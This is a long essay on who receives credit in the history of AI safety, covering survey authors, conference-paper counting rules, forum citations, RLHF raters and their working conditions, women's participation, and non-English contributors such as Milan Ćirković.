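The obvious reply to complaints about missing names is that this happens with every much-quoted statistic. People cite the unemployment rate without knowing any of the statisticians behind it. A law firm's website credits Pew Research Center's *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence* (2025) to the center itself. The think tank CFR named itself, but no researcher, in the headline of its 2026 survey of 350 experts.

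This reply is mostly right about individual names. It is weaker when a story also omits the organization's name, as two of the six did. The name "Pew" helps many readers judge how far to trust a poll, but "a survey of scientists" could have come from anyone. Pew's researchers also have an established employer to vouch for their work. Researchers at a small, grant-funded nonprofit probably need the public credit more, though nobody has measured what they lose without it.

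The few direct comparisons point in different directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) refers to the "AI Impacts Survey" but credits the next survey it discusses to "Zhang et. al". Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* names both "Grace et al" and the more famous philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose earlier survey appeared in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). But the post misreads the 2016 result from Grace's team, stating that 5% of the experts predicted catastrophe, when 5% was the median probability they gave.

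Grace doesn't meet the test for an overlooked contributor. By her account the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and reporters often quote her. Her co-authors come closer, since news stories rarely mention them and some did as much of the work on the 2023 survey as she did. Still, news stories are short, and the paper lists their names on its first page. There is also a fairly strong case that their work mattered. Other teams surveyed AI researchers before and after 2016, so someone would have produced a number, but only this series used nearly the same questions for seven years and could show that the median stayed at 5%.

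Showing that these researchers get less credit than others would require comparing how the same outlets credit similar surveys. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues would be a good match, since it is about 50% larger than the 2023 survey and recruited people in similar ways. The comparison would need to account for the number of authors, whether they gave interviews and whether a university press office promoted the paper. If reporters named O'Donovan's team in most of their stories and Grace's in half, the general habit of quoting statistics without naming the researchers would not fully explain the difference. If the rates were about equal, the complaint would apply to journalism in general and not to the treatment of AI safety's survey researchers.

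## Research papers: authors, acknowledgments and unnamed raters

Research papers record credit more carefully than news stories do, and databases copy their author lists, which lets people count authors. But a count needs rules about what to include, and most of those rules exclude some contributors.

### How counting rules remove authors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wanted to measure how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased decisions. They took the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and narrowed them down:

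1. They collected 102,329 papers.
2. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model decide whether each paper was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. For their network of co-authors, they excluded everyone with only one paper in the collection. This left 4,564 authors.

The last step removed 16,126 people, or 78% of the authors. Roytburg and Miller explain that a network with so many one-paper authors would be too sparse to analyze, and that the measured distance between the fields would partly reflect how many such authors each field has. These are good reasons in a study of collaboration, but someone with one paper could be a student who left the field, an engineer who built a single important tool, or a professor who usually publishes elsewhere.

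The rule also raises the share of authors whose work touches on both safety and ethics, from 18% of the full list to 51% of the shorter one, presumably because someone with several papers has more chances to touch on both. A historian who started from the shorter list would think the typical contributor worked on both.

Roytburg and Miller also left out arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. They reasoned that papers there may not show who really takes part in the field, and that many would count twice because they later appear at a conference. They also thought nobody could search the whole site without following links between known authors, which would predetermine the result.

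In AI safety, this rule leaves out researchers who avoid machine learning conferences. Transformer reports that when the AI professor David Krueger wrote about why safety researchers outside universities do so, one common reason was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. People who expect dangerous AI soon have the most reason to skip that wait, so they are probably underrepresented in the count.

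Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) chose papers differently in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Since AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 labs, including MIRI and FHI, and from individual researchers. Their sample therefore includes many people who skip conferences. But they found the labs and individuals through references in earlier work, so they are more likely to miss someone who worked alone or for an obscure organization. They concede that their selection may be biased.

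Roytburg and Miller study 20,690 authors, but their account of how AI safety began mentions very few of them. They trace the field to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose six authors turned the field's concerns into five technical problems. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, so the data could not have corrected this account. Their only citation for Yudkowsky's views is his 2025 book with Nate Soares, whom they name in the bibliography but not in the text. The brevity is excusable in a background section of a few paragraphs, but the section shows that researchers can count thousands of contributors and still repeat the founder-centered account.

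### Forum posts in the citation record

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field produces knowledge, rather than who writes its papers, and found four main sites: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Conference proceedings cover only some of the research papers. Someone who moderated a forum or judged a prize could have shaped what the field believed without writing a paper.

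Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where Ahmed did the research, lists the collaborators on this and a related project as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday that is critical of the AI industry. A Tech Policy Press podcast about the issue, *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*, quotes the view that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish. People inside AI safety may dispute the critics' conclusions but probably not the four sites, since they also describe forums and forecasting as central to their work.

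Forum posts are grey literature, which is work published outside journals and conferences. Databases such as DBLP, which Roytburg and Miller used, build their records from publishers' information about journals and proceedings. Forum posts have no publisher to provide this information, so they usually enter the citation record only when a later author cites them, and the writer's credit then depends on how that author wrote the citation.

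The distinction between outer and inner alignment is a good example of how citations can leave out contributors. Outer alignment means giving an AI system the right objective, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues it. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), released as a series of forum posts and as a preprint. In 2022 Richard Ngo, who compiled the founders list, compared three ways of drawing the distinction in a post on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Three years later, Roytburg and Miller cited Ngo's post for the idea instead of the 2019 paper, and their bibliography gives the post's author as "Alignment Forum".

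Ngo is well known and loses little. A less prominent writer might lose the only formal citation they ever got, and later authors who copied the reference would repeat the omission. The same bibliography credits a textbook by Dan Hendrycks to "The AI Safety Book", so the cause is probably careless handling of web pages rather than a low opinion of forum writers. It also credits a public collection of human preference judgments to "Anthropic", which leaves out both the researchers who published it and the raters who made the judgments.

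Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata, such as author, date and abstract. That is true of the web in general, but posts on the Alignment Forum have a title, a date and an author's name or pseudonym. *From paperclips to bombs* used forum data to follow how individual authors wrote about different AI risks, and found that most wrote across the whole range rather than splitting into camps. Researchers could therefore count forum contributors, although matching pseudonyms to people would take time and some of those people would object.

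### Acknowledgments and contributor roles

Authors often thank people whose work didn't earn them a place on the author list, so acknowledgments can reveal overlooked contributors. For *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics* (2019), Dung and colleagues went through the journal *Theoretical Population Biology* from 1970 to 1990 and recorded everyone who was thanked for programming but not listed as an author. In the 1970s, women made up about 59% of these programmers but only about 7% of authors.

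Some programmers' names came up repeatedly, and some of these programmers worked on papers that became famous. In a much-cited 1975 paper, the mathematician G. A. Watterson thanked "Mrs. M. Wu" (Margaret Wu, a research assistant) for help with the numerical work, especially for computing one of the tables. By today's standards she might well have been a co-author. However, an acknowledgment doesn't show how much someone contributed, and some of the programmers may only have run routine calculations.

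Nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI safety. Such a study would need different categories, because people who write the code for a machine learning paper are now usually authors. A researcher could start with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's open list, find the full text of each safety paper (the list has only titles and abstracts), and record whom the authors thank and whether it is for comments on drafts, administration, data labeling, computing help or money. The researcher could then find the people who are often thanked but rarely authors, and ask them what they did.

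Acknowledgments that thank people for comments would be the hardest to interpret. Authors sometimes thank a famous reader partly because the name impresses others, and a brief thank-you can refer to anything from sending one email to rewriting an argument. The study would also miss anyone authors forgot to thank.

Acknowledgments don't guarantee a place in later histories either. The article *IVF* argues that Robert Edwards would not have achieved in vitro fertilization without the women it describes. Edwards was the first to say that he needed them, yet decades later it still took an article to restore them to the record. The article counts patients among those who contributed knowledge, much as Star did with the epileptic patients.

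Some journals now ask for a contributor-role statement listing what each author did under standard headings. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology*, by Chevy, Min and colleagues, lists Benjamin Haller as lead on software and joint lead on methodology, with a supporting role in supervision. This is much more informative than a position in the author list. A programmer in the same field fifty years ago might have got one line of thanks.

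The standard headings include project administration and funding acquisition, so they could also record some of the work of operations staff, but only authors get roles. Readers would have learned more about Watterson from such a statement, but nothing about Wu unless someone had first made her an author. The authors also describe their own work, and the most senior one may make the final decision about who "led".

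OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) under the company's name. A long list at the back credits staff by area of work, but a citation gives only "OpenAI". The company also declined to describe how it had built its dataset or trained the model, so the report doesn't show how many raters took part or who employed them.

People who influence a company's research may not appear in a paper's author list or acknowledgments. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers and blog posts looking for anything unflattering. The employee said that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one person's anonymous account, but if it is accurate, these reviewers helped decide what the field could read, most importantly by discouraging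 work that could have led to papers.

### What raters do

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters, whom OpenAI calls labelers, took part in most of the steps:

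1. Raters wrote model answers to prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and others from the raters themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer.
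3. The first model practiced on about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and training pushed it toward higher scores. No person judged the answers at this step.
4. Raters compared answers from the finished model with answers from other models, to test whether the training had worked.

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. It then estimates the chance that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ as

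$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. One ranking of nine answers provides 36 such pairs. Although nobody rates anything in the third step, every score in it is a forecast of what these raters would have chosen.

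Researchers' judgment also shapes the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and used a screening test to pick people who were good at spotting harmful outputs. They say the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

The human data made a large difference. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks instead of the human data. These were poor substitutes, as raters preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time. Few other kinds of support work in AI safety have such direct evidence of their effect on the outcome.

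The raters who produced the training data also judged the model, which could have inflated the result. To check, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This supports the result, but it also suggests that OpenAI needed raters but could have built much the same model with different ones.

*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. It used 56 contractors, but the five most productive provided about half the data. The tasks were hard, and the researchers doubted that they could break the work into simpler ones. Losing those five would at least have slowed the project.

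### Who the raters were

OpenAI's early papers disclose quite a lot about the people who provided the feedback.

| Paper | Raters | Recruitment | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | 21 answered a voluntary survey | OpenAI hired and trained its own team | varied, but more often White and American |
| *WebGPT* | 56 | Upwork and Surge AI, with a paid trial | usually an undergraduate degree or higher |
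| Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia |

Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, while Surge AI and Scale AI supply data and the workers who label it. The *WebGPT* contractors earned an hourly rate rather than a fee per task, which gave them less reason to rush.

Some raters in these projects were named. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and Ouyang and colleagues both thank their contractors by name in the acknowledgments. Several people appear in both lists, like the programmers whom Dung and colleagues found thanked repeatedly. The lists don't describe the raters' weeks of work, but a footnote in Ouyang and colleagues records that two of the authors spent an hour each competing to write the best prompt for GPT-3, and which of them won.

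### Pay and conditions

Much of what the public knows about raters' wages comes from journalists and unions. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) investigated three contracts that OpenAI signed in late 2021 with Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers read and labeled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a separate detector for toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT. This work wasn't RLHF, because nobody ranked a model's answers.

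The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. The job took judgment, because the researchers' categories didn't settle every case. One labeler asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document contains no reply.

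Sama disputed much of this. It put the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and the workload at 70 passages a shift, and said workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. It also said the $12.50 covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, that OpenAI had set no productivity targets, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty. Perrigo had seen payslips, so the lower wage figures are fairly reliable. The evidence on counseling is weaker because it consists of four people's accounts, which the company disputes.

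Sama ended the work eight months early. It blamed a request from OpenAI for images, some of them illegal, and OpenAI called that request a miscommunication. Employees said managers instead blamed bad publicity from an earlier article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs. When Sama told them it wanted to protect them from such material, they answered that the job supported their families.

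American raters earn more but have some of the same complaints. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that some people reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, described about 1,400 raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that works for Google. General raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had master's or doctoral degrees, got $20 or more for the same kind of work, which included grading and rewriting AI responses.

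In January 2025 raters used the company's chat channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned social use of the channels during working hours. It then fired Ricardo Levario, one of the main organizers, hours after answering a complaint he had made to Hitachi. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their conditions. OpenAI had said much the same about Sama. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, notes media reports of further firings at GlobalLogic that September.

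*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reports a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Only 23% of the workers had health insurance from their employer. The most worrying result for AI safety is that 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union wants to organize these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the survey may overstate how common these problems are in the whole workforce.

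Rating is no longer always low-paid, but high pay doesn't get raters named on papers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that rate to attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those now training models, and still calls them an invisible workforce.

Some critics think companies hide these workers on purpose. Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”*, presents a sociologist who makes this claim about workers in poorer countries. Some evidence supports it. After the article about Sama's work for Facebook, a Lufthansa subsidiary asked Sama to remove signs of their business relationship from its website, and Sama did. Nondisclosure agreements also discourage raters from describing their work. But OpenAI's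 early papers named many of their raters, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of hiding them. Much of the silence is probably an unplanned result of outsourcing, since a researcher who buys labels from a contractor may never learn who made them.

### Whether raters belong in the history of AI safety

InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, both prominent in AI safety, co-wrote the paper. The researchers hired raters partly for their ability to recognize harmful outputs and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If RLHF counts as one of the field's achievements, a history of AI safety has to include the raters who provided the feedback. The same applies to the Kenyan labeling work, which OpenAI itself described as part of making AI systems safer.

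The argument against including raters in a history of AI safety is that most rating improves a product. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, and many of the prompts were ordinary requests for stories or ideas. Google used raters for its search engine long before chatbots. According to SOMO, workers in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving cars reported pay below the legal minimum. Nobody would include them in a history of AI safety just because Scale AI hired them. Many people in the field also doubt that RLHF would keep a much more capable system under control. On this view, raters belong in a history of the AI industry, alongside content moderators and warehouse staff.

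The second argument is right about most raters, but applied to all of them it would also exclude InstructGPT's authors, who were working on the same product. The fairest rule is to classify raters by the task they did. Raters belong to the field's history if safety researchers commissioned their judgments and reported a safety result that depended on them, as with InstructGPT. Checking whether a chatbot has summarized an email correctly is part of the industry's history instead. Both kinds of work went on at GlobalLogic, where the rater Rachael Sawyer worked on teaching Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content.

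The Kenyan labelers are a harder case because their work, though it helped prevent serious harm to ChatGPT's users, had little to do with the loss of control that worried the field's founders. A history that defines AI safety by that worry alone could reasonably leave them out, but it would also have to leave out much of what safety teams at AI companies do. A historian who includes them should not name them. The four who spoke to Perrigo asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods, whereas the raters who worked on InstructGPT are already named in its acknowledgments.

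## Demographic surveys and careers: women in AI safety

The best figures on women in AI safety come from surveys and application forms, where people report their own gender. Grant pages and author lists don't record gender, so they can't show how many of the field's contributors were women. The survey and application figures are all recent, and most cover either the wider effective altruism movement or people trying to enter AI safety rather than those already working in it.

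The newest figures are for applicants to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the 1,373 who completed an application and gave their gender, of whom 430 (31%) were women. Three cohorts earlier, 126 of 517 (24%) were women.

MATS also reported that its winter 2023–24 applicants included 4.6 men for every woman. The ratio was 4 to 1 among the people it accepted and 12 to 1 among mentors, who are usually established researchers.

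It gave those figures in reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the report of a 2024 project by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. About 125 alignment researchers took part, with almost nine men for every woman. A parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment found two men for every woman. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many researchers saw the posts.

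The effective altruism movement also runs its own survey. In 2024, 504 of the 1,916 people who gave their gender were women (26%). *EA Survey 2022* reports 29.3% women among 3,567 respondents. The share has been between 22% and 30% in every edition since 2014. These surveys have no response rate either, since the size of the movement is unknown.

| Period | Group | People counted | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
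| Summer 2026 | MATS applicants | 1,373 | 31% |
| 2024 | Effective altruism survey | 1,916 | 26% |
| 2024 | Alignment researchers, AE Studio | about 125 | about 10% |
| Winter 2023–24 | People MATS accepted | not given | about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | MATS mentors | not given | about 8% |
| 2022 | Effective altruism survey | 3,567 respondents | 29% |

The rows for alignment researchers and for winter 2023–24 convert ratios of men to women into percentages, so they leave out non-binary people.

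For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts women at about 28% of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and 27% in Britain. The ratio has barely changed since 2010 in almost all the countries covered, which do not include China. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) gives a lower figure of 22% for the AI workforce, and *Voices of Her* (2023) gives 18% for AI scholars with more than 100 citations. Women were 23.2% of first authors and 21.7% of last authors at three major language-processing conferences between 1979 and 2021, according to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026).

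Women therefore make up at least as large a share of recent MATS applicants as of AI researchers in general, but a much smaller share of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed. Only about a dozen of the 125 people in that sample were women. If the true share were 20%, a random sample of that size would rarely contain only 10% women. But the survey recruited through two forums, which could explain the low figure if women in the field read them less. The share of women among mentors is just as low, and that figure doesn't depend on who reads the forums.

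### Whether fewer women were there

Judging by the figures, women may be absent from histories of AI safety because there were few to write about. There are at least three other possible explanations: women may have held roles that histories skip, received less credit for the same work, or left before anyone wrote the history. All four could be true, and each needs its own evidence.

Yearly staff lists from the early institutes would be the best evidence of how many early researchers were women. None of the surveys covers the years before 2014, when the Singularity Institute was already 14 years old. Women were probably a small minority of researchers in those years too, but this is an inference from their low share among mentors in one program in 2023–24.

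Anna Salamon is the only woman among the eleven founders on Richard Ngo's list, but a list this short can't show much. If women were 20% of the reasonable candidates, someone choosing eleven names without regard to gender would pick one woman or none about a third of the time. If they were 10%, this would happen about 70% of the time. Ngo's list is therefore compatible with a fair choice from a very male group, but it can't show that the choice was fair, and the calculation works only if everyone agrees who the candidates were.

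MATS's records also indicate that most of the gender imbalance was already there when people applied. Over its last four cohorts, 7.8% of female applicants and 8.2% of male applicants met the standard mentors set for admission. Women did slightly better in two cohorts and slightly worse in the other two. MATS had to estimate this outcome for the two older cohorts, but there is no sign of a large difference at selection.

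### Roles that histories skip

The second explanation requires evidence that women and men did different jobs and that histories mention some of those jobs less often. Published accounts do mostly name thinkers. An invented example shows what would follow if women and men also did different jobs.

An imaginary institute has 30 researchers and 10 operations staff, with 6 women in each group, so women are 12 of its 40 staff, or 30%. A historian who writes only about research can name at most 6 women among 30 people, or 20%. Even if the historian treats every researcher fairly, leaving out operations staff excludes half of the women but only 4 of the 28 men.

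No AI safety organization seems to have published a breakdown of its staff by both gender and role. The closest figures come from the 2024 effective altruism survey, which asked people how they mainly aimed to have an impact through their careers.

| Main strategy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 20.2% | 14% |
| Organization-building skills | 7.8% | 13% |
| Community building | 5% | 8.5% |
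| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% |

Given the numbers of men and women in the survey, women would make up about 21% of those pursuing research but about 39% of those building organizations. The gap is in the same direction as in the invented example but less than half as wide. These figures describe people's strategies, which may not match their jobs, and most of the respondents don't work on AI.

There is a similar split within research. MATS compared the interests of 719 applicants to two of its programs. Interest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, skewed most toward men, and interest in AI governance skewed most toward women. A history that covers only technical research would therefore probably leave out some women researchers.

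The named cases in the record fit this explanation only loosely. Amy Willey Labenz, Tanya Singh and Heather Bradshaw-Martin all did administrative work that most accounts leave out, but so did Tyler Emerson and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. A history that leaves out administrators also leaves out many men, and because the field has so few women, most of those left out may be men.

### Credit for the same work

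To show that women got less credit, a study has to compare similar work by women and men. The historian of science Margaret Rossiter coined the term "Matilda effect" for the tendency to overlook women's scientific work or attribute it to men. *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (2026) measures this effect by dividing women's share of all authors by their share of corresponding authors, the people whom readers contact about a paper and often regard as its leaders. A result above 1 means that women make up a smaller share of corresponding authors, the more prestigious position, than of authors overall. This ratio alone can't separate unfair credit from real differences in seniority.

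Citations allow a closer comparison. Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, analyzed 394,432 papers and the 752,742 citations between them. They sorted papers by the gender of the first and last authors, then tested whether citations favored one group:

1. They removed citations to an author's own papers and to those of close collaborators.
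2. They replaced each remaining citation with one to a randomly chosen eligible paper, and repeated this 100 times to find how many citations each group would get by chance. Papers with women as both first and last author (or as sole author) received 10.1% fewer than expected.
3. They repeated the test but drew each replacement from papers on the same topic, from the same country and in a venue of the same rank. The shortfall was now 6.3%.

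More than a third of the gap came from where women worked and what they worked on, and the rest remained among broadly similar papers. The shortfall was three times as large for conference papers as for journal papers, which matters for AI because many of its most prestigious venues, such as NeurIPS, are conferences. It stayed roughly stable even though the share of papers with a woman as first or last author rose from 15% in 1990 to 33% in 2023.

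The study has two weaknesses for this purpose. Nakajima and colleagues inferred gender from first names and countries, aiming for at least 90% accuracy, because databases don't record how people describe their own gender. They could assign both a gender and a country to only about half the authors. They matched papers by topic and venue but couldn't judge the papers' quality, so the 6.3% shortfall isn't a direct measure of bias.

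Even if bias explains the whole citation gap, a paper that would have had 100 citations gets about 94. That is unfair and can add up over a career, but it wouldn't remove anyone from a history. No comparable study exists for AI safety, and one based on conference papers would miss the forum posts on which many reputations in the field rest. The effect also doesn't show up in every case. When reporters name anyone from Katja Grace's survey team, they usually name her and leave out her co-authors, several of them men. The women thanked for programming in old genetics papers are a much better example of overlooked contributors, but they worked in another field and period.

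### Anna Salamon and Jessica Taylor

Two careers at the same institute show how differently the record treats different kinds of work.

Anna Salamon was working at the Singularity Institute by 2009, when she helped recruit Labenz. In 2012 she and Luke Muehlhauser published "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", arguing that machines could exceed human intelligence and improve themselves quickly. The same year she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning and introduced many people to AI safety.

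Salamon did research, recruited staff and built an organization. Ngo counts her as a founder, but the short 2018 version of Wikipedia's article on the institute doesn't mention her. The paper is easy to find and has her name on it, while the recruiting is on record because Labenz happened to mention it to 80,000 Hours nine years later. Salamon probably had similar conversations with other people who joined, but a historian could learn of them only by asking.

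Jessica Taylor joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a researcher in 2015. Taylor's best-known idea is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of the actions a person might plausibly take, instead of always choosing the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing, which limits the damage if the scores are wrong in some unusual case. Credit for the idea is clear because Taylor was the sole author of the paper that introduced it.

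Joint papers are less predictable. "Logical Induction" (2016), one of MIRI's main technical results, lists Taylor last of five authors, and the usual short citation names only the first, Scott Garrabrant. "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", from the same year, lists Taylor first, so the short citation omits Yudkowsky. Ngo gave Andrew Critch, a co-author of both papers, as an example of the field's "old guard", but did not include Taylor among his examples for any period. He gave only a few names for each period, so this is weak evidence of neglect.

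Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and in 2021 published a long essay on LessWrong describing secrecy and psychological pressure at the institute. Others who had been involved disputed parts of it in the comments. The argument was about how the institute and the people around it treated staff in general, not women specifically. The essay is now one of the more prominent documents about Taylor's time there, and a historian who started from it might learn more about the dispute than about the research.

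### Women who left

To show that women left AI safety at a higher rate than men, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and ask those who quit why they did. No one has published such a study.

In the effective altruism surveys, people who joined the movement recently are more often women than people who joined long ago, yet women's overall share has hardly changed since 2018. Women might be leaving faster than men, or the movement might have become better at recruiting them. Surveying only the people present in a given year can't distinguish between these explanations. When MATS asked about this, AE Studio found no major differences in gender ratio by experience overall. The ratio appeared closer to five men per woman among the newest alignment researchers, but that group was too small to support a conclusion.

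Nakajima and colleagues cite earlier research showing that women in computer science as a whole have shorter publishing careers than men. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* connects low retention of underrepresented groups to poor experiences at work, including a weak sense of belonging. These findings make it plausible that some women left AI safety for similar reasons, but neither measures whether this happened.

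Published accounts of harassment mostly concern effective altruism as a whole. *Why do EA events attract more men than women?* reports on two small discussion groups in London in 2018, one with four men and the other with three women, including the organizer. The women had occasionally experienced some sexual harassment and were uncomfortable with anti-feminist views at events. They said these problems weren't a major factor in whether they attended, and put more emphasis on lack of time. But all three women attended regularly, so their group couldn't include anyone whom harassment had driven away.

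Much more serious allegations followed in February 2023, when TIME magazine reported that seven women connected with the movement had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One man then wrote that he was among the people the article described, apologized, and resigned from the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The women's accounts can't show how common such misconduct was, or how much of it happened in AI safety.

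Such cases can also leave gaps in the record of unrelated work. A woman who leaves after a complaint may delete her posts, decline interviews or ask a former employer to remove her name from its website. An organization may say nothing about her to protect her privacy, or because it has agreed not to. Later writers may then avoid her name for fear of reopening the matter, leaving out her research or organizing along with the complaint. A historian can usually describe the work without mentioning why she left, but should ask her first if she has chosen to stay out of public view.

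## Sources outside English: contributors, translators and indexing

AI safety's founding documents and nearly all its histories are in English. A scientist in Belgrade who publishes in English can still lose credit when a database garbles a name or a later writer reorders the authors. People who discuss AI risk in Chinese or French may not appear in English histories at all. When work is translated, readers often don't learn who translated it.

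### Milan Ćirković and the "anthropic shadow"

Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, was a longtime associate of FHI. He and Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Sandberg counts the book among FHI's key early achievements.

Ćirković was also first author of the paper that introduced the "anthropic shadow". A disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so the disasters in humanity's past are a biased sample of those that could have happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated the bias in a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $P$ of happening in some period, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Given that people are still here, the chance that it happened is

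$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, the result is about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger only by their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so a clean record is no evidence that disasters nobody would survive are unlikely. For this reason, Ćirković and his co-authors criticized a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for relying partly on the solar system's continued existence.

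The journal gives Ćirković's Belgrade address for correspondence. The author order isn't alphabetical, so it probably reflects how much each author contributed. The simple case also builds on a paper Ćirković published alone in 2007. A Serbian ministry paid for part of his work, and he thanked FHI for its hospitality. The acknowledgments also list eight people and a consortium of libraries for "technical assistance", which may have included obtaining articles.

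In his history of FHI, Sandberg, the second author, attributes the paper to "Bostrom, Ćirković, and Sandberg", though his footnote to that sentence gives the published order. He may have listed the names alphabetically, which would also explain why the sentence before puts Bostrom ahead of the physicist Max Tegmark, the first author of another paper. But he lists the names for a third paper in an order that is neither alphabetical nor the published one, so he may have written names down as they came to mind. He doesn't seem to have been trying to claim credit, since he moved himself from second place to last.

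Author order matters because a short citation names only the first author. Thomas's later critique, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, cites the paper as "Ćirković et al." A reader who copied the order from Sandberg's text would write "Bostrom et al." and credit the paper to the most famous of the three.

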